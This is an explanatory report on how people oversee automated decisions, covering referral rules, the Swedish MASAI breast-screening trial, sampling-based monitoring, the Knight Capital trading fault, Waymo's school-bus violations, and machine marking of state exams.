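Another rule is to refer a case when two independent judgements differ, which people did long before AI. In the German breast-screening programme, for example, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

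Passing on the cases where two judges disagree can catch errors that a confidence rule misses, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence estimate. But two judges may make the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 5 per cent of decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25 per cent of cases. If half of each model's errors are shared, both are wrong on 2.5 per cent, ten times as many, and if they also give the same wrong answer, nobody will look at those cases. Two models trained on the same teachers' marks may well share this many errors. A person used as the second judge is more likely to make different errors from the model, but she has to judge every case, so the organisation saves much less work.

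### Training the model to use the examiner's strengths

The rules so far apply to a model that is already trained. In "learning to defer", engineers train the model to work with a particular person. Suppose the model marks 1,000 scripts, 800 of them arguments and 200 about poetry.

| | Arguments (800) | Poetry (200) | All scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner alone | 90% | 88% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary model alone | 95% | 70% | 90% |
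| Ordinary model, examiner marks the poetry | 95% | 88% | 93.6% |
| Specialised model alone | 97% | 50% | 87.6% |
| Specialised model, examiner marks the poetry | 97% | 88% | 95.2% |

If the examiner always marks the poetry, engineers can let the model get worse at marking poetry to make it slightly better at marking arguments. This specialised model is the worst marker in the table when it works alone, but the best when it works with her. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of training a model to make up for a person's weaknesses instead of minimising its own average error.

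One way is to give the model a seventh possible answer besides the marks from 1 to 6, "pass this to the examiner". The training data contain the correct mark and the examiner's own mark for each script. If the model keeps a script, its training penalty depends on whether its mark is wrong. If it passes the script on, the penalty depends on whether the examiner's mark is wrong, with an amount added for her time. An error count jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) therefore provides a smooth substitute which, given enough data and a flexible enough model, leads to the same referral rule as the true penalty. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) presents a similar method, which trains the algorithm and the routing of cases to suit each other and can take the person's time into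 account.

In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) tested such training on scientific discovery and medical diagnosis. Their human–machine teams did better than either the people or the machines alone. Most experiments in which a person reviewed a stronger system's answers found no such gain. But much of the evidence for learned referral comes from existing datasets. Some of the experts in the 2020 experiments on "learning to defer", including those who read chest X-rays, were simulated and so didn't get tired or bored as people do.

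The method also needs a record of how each person decides, which many organisations don't have. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) is one of several later papers on managing with fewer examples. Even a good record goes out of date when the examiner retires or improves at marking poetry. If the board lacks examiners and lets the specialised model mark everything, half of the poetry marks will be wrong.

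### Dividing a single decision

Referral gives each whole case to either the system or a person. The researchers who oppose high-stakes use of systems that aren't clearly better than people also suggest dividing the decision, so that the system and the person each handle the parts they do best. Some airports already run border control roughly this way. An electronic gate checks the passport, while officers and sniffer dogs deal with customs and drugs.

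The proposal is stricter than the usual accounts of teamwork, because the officer shouldn't second-guess the gate and in many cases needn't know its result. This lets her concentrate on her own part of the job, but it is safe only if the gate checks passports better than a person and is close to perfect. Otherwise somebody has to watch the gate, which brings back the problem of monitoring a mostly reliable machine. The problem may get worse, since people neglect a reliable machine more when they have other work.

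Many decisions are hard to divide between a person and a system because their parts depend on each other. If a program checks an essay's spelling while an examiner judges the argument, the program may penalize a pupil who deliberately misspells a character's speech to suggest an accent. Old research on clinical prediction suggests a more promising division, because it found that people are better at gathering information than at combining it. A doctor could examine the patient and record her findings on a form, and a system could turn them into an estimate of risk. She would still have to notice anything important that the form has no box for.

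### The Swedish trial of breast screening

The best evidence on which decisions to pass to a person comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening in Sweden. There, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every examination, although the vast majority of women screened don't have cancer. The trial used an AI system to decide which examinations needed a second radiologist.

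Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the group's examinations. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

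The manufacturer set the score to place about a tenth of examinations at each level, so it isn't a probability of cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows what the levels meant in practice.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
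| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, except the extra-high group | 2,385 | 72 | 30.2 |
| 10, extra high | 490 | 136 | 277.6 |

Radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 examinations scored 1 to 7, so it makes sense to use the second reading elsewhere. But the table counts only the cancers they found, and they knew the scores when they looked. Lång and colleagues mention earlier studies of the same software in which 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, compared with only 45 per cent of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. Under the trial's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader, though some may not have been visible to anyone.

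The results for all the women come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and, for interval cancers, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
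| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

After a change that mostly removed human checks, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12 per cent reduction. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The trial did meet the standard the researchers had set beforehand, which was to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers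 in exchange for the saved work.

It is also unclear how much the extra detection helped. The groups were almost the same size and should have started with similar numbers of cancers, yet over the whole period doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The additional 65 may reflect chance, tumours that would have surfaced later in the standard group, or tumours that would never have caused trouble. Early treatment helps with some of the tumours that would have surfaced later, but it only harms women whose tumours are harmless. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the discovery of harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer.

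MASAI tested the referral rule together with the scores and marks on the screen. The gain in detection probably came from the scores and marks, because removing a second reader is very unlikely to help find more cancers. The reduction in work probably came from the referral rule. Only a trial that tests them separately could confirm this.

The radiologists' judgement mattered too. The researchers had told them to recall everyone in the extra-high group except obvious false alarms, but Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent. In the interim data, 136 of the 189 women they recalled from this group had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have sent many healthy women for further tests. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and all worked at one site with one type of X-ray machine, so a clinic with newer staff might not do as well.

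Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping that they would look harder at high-risk images and recall fewer healthy women with low scores. This makes use of automation bias, and it seems to have worked on average. But a woman with a low score and a real tumour is worse off, because her only reader has just seen that the software rated her low-risk. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method, so any such over-reliance would now develop in routine care.

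### Other referral rules in breast screening

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used disagreement between radiologists and AI to help decide which examinations needed further review. Radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had picked it out, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). That review warns against averaging this result with MASAI's, because the trials asked different questions. The increase in cancers found was much smaller than in MASAI, perhaps because radiologists saw the AI's findings only at the meeting, but the software also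 differed.

A Spanish trial went further than either by letting AI clear low-risk examinations with no human reader, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent among 31,301 women, according to the summary on cancer.fr. *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, in Radiology Business, reports that cancer detection rose by over 15 per cent and recalls by around 14 per cent.

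During the trial, radiologists also read every examination in the standard way, so they could catch cancers in images that the software had cleared. A clinic that adopted the method to save work would stop doing this. Unless it kept sending some of the cleared images to a radiologist, the first sign that the software had begun to miss a certain kind of tumour might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

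## How can people supervise decisions that are too fast or too many to review?

A breast clinic that lets software clear low-risk images on its own can still supervise those decisions as a group, even though it won't know about a missed tumour at the time. It can check a sample of the cleared images for errors, count the cancers that surface later, and switch the software off if either number is too high. This is aggregate monitoring, which means supervising a system through samples, statistics and incident reports instead of reviewing each decision.

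Before launch, the organisation writes down what the system may do and the limits its results must stay within. Once the system is running, people check a random sample of decisions, compare decisions with later outcomes, compare results between groups, watch for changes over time, and read complaints. When a result crosses its limit, somebody restricts the system, stops it or goes back to an earlier version. Setting the limits before launch helps because the people who would have to stop a running system often have reasons to wait for another month of figures.

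### How many decisions to check

The exam board that found no disastrous marks in 3,000 scripts could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. The same reasoning works for any sample. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

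*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* random checks turn up no errors, the board can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. By the same formula, it needs to check about 1,500 scripts (3 × 500) to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error that affects 1 script in 500.

The sampling rate determines how many people an error is likely to reach before anyone sees it. If the board checks a random 1 per cent of marks, on average about 100 pupils get a wrong mark by the time a checker finds the first one. For a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the number is about 300. These numbers don't depend on how rare the error is, because a rarer error takes longer to find but also reaches people more slowly. The board can reduce them by checking more scripts, or it can hold back all the results until the checks are complete, which a trading firm can't do.

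All of this assumes the checkers are right. If the model mismarks 1 per cent of scripts and a checker wrongly disputes 2 per cent of the correct marks, 1,500 checks will find at most 15 real errors and raise about 30 false alarms. A panel should therefore settle the disputed marks, since 45 scripts are few enough to review again.

### Errors that a random sample misses

Random samples are poor at finding errors concentrated in a small group, because they include so few of its cases. In the earlier example of 100,000 pupils, the model mismarked half the scripts of the 8,000 with an unusual writing style. A board that suspects writing style matters can draw 250 scripts from that group and 250 from everyone else. It will find about 125 errors in the first sample and 3 in the second. The combined error rate of 26 per cent overstates the rate for all pupils, because the group makes up half the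 scripts sampled but only 8 per cent of pupils. Weighting each sample's error rate by its group's share of pupils gives 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 1.1%, or about 5 per cent.

For very rare errors, no practical random sample is large enough. An error that affects 1 script in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks to find, three times the number of scripts in this example. Checkers have to look where such errors are likely, such as in very short answers, new types of question, and marks far from the pupil's other results. Complaints also help, but they come mostly from people who know how to complain, and hardly any pupils will report a mark that is too high.

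People can check decisions against their later outcomes, without relying on anyone's opinion of the decisions. A bank can see which borrowers repaid, and it could also lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Some of these loans would fail, and the results might take years, but the bank would find out whether its model had been turning away good borrowers.

### Watching for drift

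A system that passed every test at launch can get worse even if nobody changes it. The cases it receives may change, for example when pupils start writing with an AI assistant. The right answer to the same case may also change, since a borrower with a given income and debt is less likely to repay in a recession. Both changes are called drift, and a broader use of the term includes the supplier's updates to the system.

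The board can detect a change in the cases by comparing the length and vocabulary of this year's essays with last year's, without knowing any right answers. It can detect a change in the right answers only from outcomes or new human checks. When the system is updated, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same few thousand cases and examine every result that differs.

Small samples make drift hard to see. If the error rate is normally 2 per cent, checking 1,500 decisions a month will turn up 30 errors on average. The board might investigate whenever there are 41 or more, which would happen in about 3 per cent of months even if the error rate had not changed. If the rate rose to 3 per cent, the board would catch the rise in the first month about three times in four. With only 200 checks a month, and a rule that gave a similar number of false alarms, it would catch the rise about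 one time in four.

In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, clinical safety officers watch for drift, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and software can warn them when an important measure goes outside its allowed range.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Monthly samples can't prevent the damage from a fault that does its harm in a single morning. Knight Capital was an American broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

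In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that had once switched this function on, so the server began running it again. The function used to stop once it had traded enough shares, but Knight had moved the share counter in 2005 without retesting it. As a result, the server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed.

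From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large volume of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way.

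In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ultimately lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

The humans in charge couldn't diagnose the router's fault as quickly as it could trade, even though people had written its code and could read every line. An opaque system would probably have taken them longer to diagnose.

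### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

A pre-trade limit is a rule that software applies to each order before it leaves the firm. It might block an order that is too large, repeats an earlier one, or takes the firm's total exposure above a set amount. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million a second. An automatic block tied to the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second. A 2010 American rule already required brokers to have such controls. Knight had given one trading group an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, but the router had none.

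Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market. The firm fixed that system but, as the SEC noted, didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. An incident report is much more useful if somebody asks where else the same thing could happen.

A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and blocks new ones. A person can trigger it, or software can do so when losses reach a set limit. A firm should stop a system when the probability that an alarm is real, multiplied by the harm per minute of letting a faulty system run, exceeds the cost per minute of stopping it. At Knight, the harm was $10 million a minute. If stopping would have cost $100,000 a minute in lost business, the staff should have disconnected the router once they thought the chance of a fault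 was above 1 per cent. To do that, they needed authority to act before they understood the cause, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

Market-wide halts apply the same principle across many firms. In the United States, exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is late in the day. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. The thresholds are public and the halt is automatic, so it doesn't depend on an official being willing to order it. But a halt that triggers too easily can do harm, because investors who need cash can't sell during it and the prospect of one can make people sell sooner. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. It closed the market early on two of the first four days, once within half an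 hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

### Release in stages

Organisations can limit the damage from an unknown fault by releasing a system gradually. Knight installed its code in stages, on a few servers a day. But the trading programme it was written for didn't open until 1 August, so the earlier stages never tested it on the orders that caused the trouble. A stage is useful only if the system handles real cases and somebody checks the results before the next stage begins.

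Utah's 2026 pilot, in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions, has a better design. Under the plan, doctors check a first batch of renewals in each class of medicine before the system may renew that class without their review. Checking each class separately makes sense because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system will handle antidepressants well.

If doctors checked a batch of 250 renewals and found no errors, then by the sampling formula the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. A dangerous combination of drugs that affects 1 patient in 5,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the batch. The first patients may also be healthier than later ones. A clean batch is a good reason to let the system renew more prescriptions, but doctors should keep checking a sample of them, and the state should decide in advance what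 would make it require full checks again.

### Driverless taxis that passed school buses

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has perhaps the best published safety record of any system that acts without a person's approval. By its own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95 per cent lower.

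The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than people, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

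The two injury figures agree closely, which is reassuring, but both rest on crash reports that Waymo files and mileage that it chooses to disclose. Its rivals don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The researchers also had to review crash reports one by one to decide which were comparable with human crashes, and the institute's president said the federal data weren't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

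Figures for individual cities need particular care. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. If they crashed at the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, we would expect only 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and there would be a 15 per cent chance of none. The combined result for all cities is much stronger evidence.

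None of these figures would have shown that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus, and federal regulators opened an investigation the next month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations, including one in which the car passed while a pupil was still in the road. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents never counted as crashes. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, whom Infobae also cites, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can make unusual cases like these seem less important.

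Random sampling would also have been too slow to catch the Austin violations. They averaged 1.5 a week, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), while the whole fleet drove about 2 million miles a week. If Waymo had watched a random 1 per cent of its recordings, about 300 violations would have had to occur for it to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, which would take nearly four years at Austin's rate. The school district found the violations because its buses carried cameras that record any vehicle passing an extended stop arm. Waymo could have run a similar check by reviewing every recording in which its software detected a school bus.

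The fault arose because Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car could stop for a bus, determine that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. That is a reason to repeat old tests after every update.

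Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by accident investigators at the NTSB, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, so the human check made the decision worse. Five other vehicles, with human drivers, also passed the bus.

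In November 2026, regulators began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A repair needs to be monitored with the same targeted count that exposed the fault.

### Stopping a system that is usually better

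On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo pointed reporters to its overall safety record.

The company's argument has some force, because the harm from stopping a system includes any harm done by whatever replaces it. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do, so if people drove the fleet's 2 million weekly miles, there would be about six more injury crashes a week. Shutting down the whole fleet over the school buses might therefore injure more people than it protected. But the district had asked for a stop in only one city at certain hours, which would do far less harm. Keeping the cars off streets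 with bus stops at those times would have done even less. Being able to switch off only the part that fails matters more as a system gets better on average, because a full shutdown then does more harm.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo had already paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars after similar incidents that spring, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars can still use ordinary streets, but Waymo has to show that it has fixed the problem before they can return to the freeways. Waymo's crash record couldn't settle the matter, because the human figures it uses for comparison exclude freeway driving.

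These restrictions protect people only from later errors. An exam board can sometimes correct earlier errors too, as Massachusetts did with machine-scored essays, but a school can't undo an injury to a child. Aggregate monitoring therefore suits reversible decisions better than irreversible ones, unless automatic limits keep each irreversible mistake small. It also works better when whoever receives the warning has the power to act on it. The Austin district had the best evidence about the buses but could only write a letter, while the motor vehicle department could order the cars off the road.

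## What oversight works when machines mark exams and essays?

The exam board in the earlier sections is invented, but real education authorities face the same choices, and some already let machines mark most written answers. The authorities differ in whether a person or a machine marks first and in what leads a person to look at an answer.

| | Who marks first | What a person also marks |
|---|---|---|
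| Texas | Machine | A random tenth, answers the machine finds difficult, and any answer a district pays to have re-marked |
| Massachusetts | Machine | About a tenth of essays |
| New Jersey, around 2016 | One person and one machine, separately | Essays on which the two marks differed widely, which went to a second person |
| New Jersey, 2026 | Machine | Unusual and borderline answers |
| England | A person | Samples during marking, and scripts that a school queries |

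### How Texas divides the marking

Texas redesigned its state tests (STAAR) in 2023, and they now require six to seven times as many written answers. Using only human markers would have cost up to $20 million more a year, according to The Austin Chronicle, so the state began using a scoring engine that December. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the engine learned from 3,000 answers that people had marked in two rounds. With the engine, the state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary markers, down from about 6,000.

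The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes what happens to an essay:

1. Software gives zero to any essay that is blank, has eight words or fewer, or copies most of its text from the question or the reading passage. A few similar rules also produce automatic zeros. No person marks these essays.
2. The engine marks all the others.
3. About a tenth of essays go to people at random. People also mark essays with unfamiliar vocabulary or odd combinations of marks, and those on which the engine's confidence is lowest.
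4. Two people mark each ordinary referred essay without seeing the engine's mark, and an expert steps in if they are more than one point apart. The human mark is final.
5. A few days after the test closes, engineers retrain the engine on some of that year's randomly chosen essays. The new version then marks everything again, except that human marks stand.

In spring 2024, people marked 28.2 per cent of the 9.7 million written answers in reading and language arts. The marking engine is retrained on answers from this year's pupils as well as earlier ones, which is a sensible protection against drift.

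Each human reader gives an essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions, such as grammar and spelling. On the random essays, two readers gave the same mark in a category 60 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The engine has two models for each category, which imitate the two readers, and these matched a reader 60 to 76 per cent of the time. The engine's average marks were also close to the human averages, including for Black, Latino and white pupils, pupils from poor families and pupils still learning English.

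This is fairly good evidence that the engine predicts one reader's mark about as well as another reader does, because the essays were chosen at random and the readers couldn't simply agree with the machine. However, the engine's maker, Cambium, helped run the scoring and documented the results, and the comparison can't detect a bias that the readers share.

The referral rule also seems to pick out the right essays. The engine's final mark in a category matched the human one 27 to 50 per cent of the time on low-confidence essays, compared with 49 to 61 per cent on random essays. These figures are lower than those for single readers because the final mark adds two readers' points, which leaves more ways to differ. But human readers also agreed with each other less on the low-confidence essays, by about 12 percentage points on average. Sending a hard essay to people therefore gives the pupil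 a better mark, though it may still be unreliable.

One weakness is that Texas defines low confidence as the bottom tenth, so the rule would refer roughly the same share of essays even if the engine became worse at marking everything. Texas would have to detect the decline through the random checks. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and re-marks every affected answer if an engine doesn't match human marking well enough.

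The automatic zeros leave a more serious gap. About 16 per cent of third-grade essays got one in 2024, compared with 7 to 12 per cent in the other grades. Many of these essays surely deserved zero, since a pupil can't do much in eight words. But the random tenth is drawn only from the remaining essays, so it can't show whether the software wrongly gave zero to a child who quoted heavily from the passage. Re-marking a few hundred randomly chosen zeros would fill this gap at little expense.

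### Why a third of Dallas's re-marks rose

A district can ask for a person to re-mark an answer, for itself or for a parent. Dallas did so for 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35 per cent received higher marks, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). At one high school, the new marks moved seven pupils from a fail to a pass in English. The year before, about 43 per cent of Dallas's re-marked tests had received higher marks.

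The one-third figure would be high even if the engine were exactly as generous as human markers, because a re-mark can apparently raise a mark but never lower it. The figure therefore doesn't show that the engine marks a third of essays too low. The newspaper reports the rule against lowering marks as the agency's policy. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) is less clear, since it says only that the agency will waive the fee if the score "changes".

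Suppose the engine and a human marker give the same total on half of all essays, and the human is higher on 25 per cent and lower on 25 per cent. If a district sent in a random batch for human re-marking, 25 per cent of the marks would rise and the rest would stay the same. Nobody would see which essays a person would have marked lower. Agreement on totals is probably below half, as Texas's engine matched the human mark on only 49 to 61 per cent of random essays even within a single category.

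Dallas's batch wasn't random either. The district pays $50 for each mark that doesn't change, so it has good reason to pick essays whose marks look too low, such as a zero for a pupil who writes well in class. On the reported figures, it would have owed about $176,000 for the 65 per cent that stayed the same. Given that incentive, a rise in 35 per cent of cases is weak evidence that the engine is harsh. According to an agency official, humans originally marked some of the answers that districts challenge.

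A Texas court took a similar view in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the tests. The court wrote that a re-mark can show whether the machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

Across the state, about 70 per cent of third-grade marks rose when re-marked, compared with 28 per cent for all grades. In Dallas, which sent in about 450 third-grade tests, 85 per cent rose, nearly 40 per cent of them by 4 points or more on a 10-point scale. Districts presumably chose cases in much the same way in every grade, and marks in every grade could only go up, so neither selection nor that rule explains the difference between grades. The automatic zeros might explain it, because they were most common in the third grade the year before, but this is a guess. To test it, the state could have people re-mark a random batch of third-grade essays, including zeros,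 and record marks that fall as well as those that rise.

Re-marks on request also help only the pupils someone pays for. The principal of the Dallas high school told the newspaper that few of his pupils' parents would risk $50 on a second opinion. Texas handled another part of the same tests better in 2026. In September, the Texas Tribune reported that experts had reviewed brief typed answers, which the scoring engine doesn't mark, in more than 1.6 million exams. They decided, for example, whether "ferst" should count when the answer was "first". About 27,200 pupils, or 1.7 per cent, gained credit without having to ask. Five districts and nine schools got better official ratings as a result.

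The review corrected the marking rule, so every pupil who had written the same thing benefited. A successful re-mark in Dallas corrects only one essay, so a child whose essay was mis-marked in the same way keeps the lower mark if their district didn't pay for a re-mark.

### The fault that a teacher found in Massachusetts

Massachusetts also has a machine mark its state essays, and a person marks 10 per cent of them as a check. In mid-July 2025, a teacher in Lowell noticed that some pupils' marks didn't fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent reread three of the essays. One mark was off by one point and another by two, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 when she thought it deserved a 6.

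The state's contractor traced the problem to a temporary technical fault and re-marked the affected essays. The fault affected about 1,400 essays out of 750,000, spread over 145 districts, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The teacher could report the fault in time because the state sends districts preliminary results and lets them report discrepancies before it publishes the final ones.

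The fault affected about 1 essay in 536. By the sampling formula for rare errors, re-marking about 1,600 essays at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected essay. The state's checkers marked about 75,000. If those essays were drawn at random from the whole period, about 140 of them would have been affected.

It is unclear why their marks hadn't already exposed the fault, but averages could have hidden it. If each of those 140 essays had lost 3 points, the average machine mark in the sample would have fallen by 140 × 3 ÷ 75,000, or less than 0.006 of a point, which nobody would notice. Small differences between two marks are also normal, so the two Lowell essays that were off by one and two points wouldn't have stood out. The 0 that should have been a 6 would have stood out, but only if somebody had checked the largest gaps one by one instead of looking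 at averages.

If a third of the faulty essays had a gap that large, as in Lowell, finding one would take about 4,800 random re-marks instead of 1,600. The state re-marked many times that number. The assistant superintendent suggested that having people check 10 per cent of essays might not be enough, but on these figures the state could have learned more from the checks it already made. Somebody could read each essay on the day its second mark arrives if the person and the machine are at least 4 points apart.

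The teacher had an advantage over someone checking a random sample, because she knew what her pupils could usually write. She also saw their essays and marks side by side. An authority that publishes only the marks, or publishes them after the deadline for corrections, would lose this source of warnings. But teachers are less likely to complain about an essay that gets a 6 and deserves a 2, so their reports can't replace a random sample.

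### Fewer human markers in New Jersey and New Zealand

In New Jersey around 2016, a person and a machine each marked every essay, and a second person read it if the two marks were far apart. This system would probably have caught the zero from Lowell immediately. The state later relied increasingly on the machine, which by 2025 marked about 90 per cent of essays alone, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*.

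For its new tests in 2026, New Jersey hired Cambium, one of the companies involved in Texas's marking. The contract proposal assumes that people will mark 25 per cent of answers, which would mean more answers get human attention than in 2025. But under the old design people checked essays on which the machine was confident, while under the new one they mostly see essays that the machine flags. The machine may not flag an unusual essay if it is confident in a wrong mark. The state says it also regularly checks the machine's marks against human marks. The value of these checks will depend on how many unflagged essays they include.

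The state's largest teachers' union wants a person to check the writing of any pupil who fails a machine-marked test. Choosing essays for review by their stakes would protect the pupils with the most to lose, but it would do nothing for a pupil who passed by mistake and needed extra help. The second marker should also see some passing essays, without being told which essays passed, or she may mark too leniently because she knows they all failed.

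New Zealand uses AI to mark reading, writing and maths tests that pupils need for their school qualifications. The number of human check markers fell from 100 in 2024 to 34, according to a teachers' union paper reported by the Otago Daily Times. According to the union paper, the country's qualifications authority claims that the AI agrees with human markers at least 80 per cent of the time, and that this is at least as good as the agreement between two people.

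An agreement rate means little without the marking scale. In Texas, the same engine agreed with people on 93 to 98 per cent of short answers worth one point, but on only about 50 to 60 per cent of essay marks in a single category. Even a useless program can have a high agreement rate on a simple scale. If 80 per cent of pupils deserve a pass, a program that passes everybody agrees with a perfect marker 80 per cent of the time.

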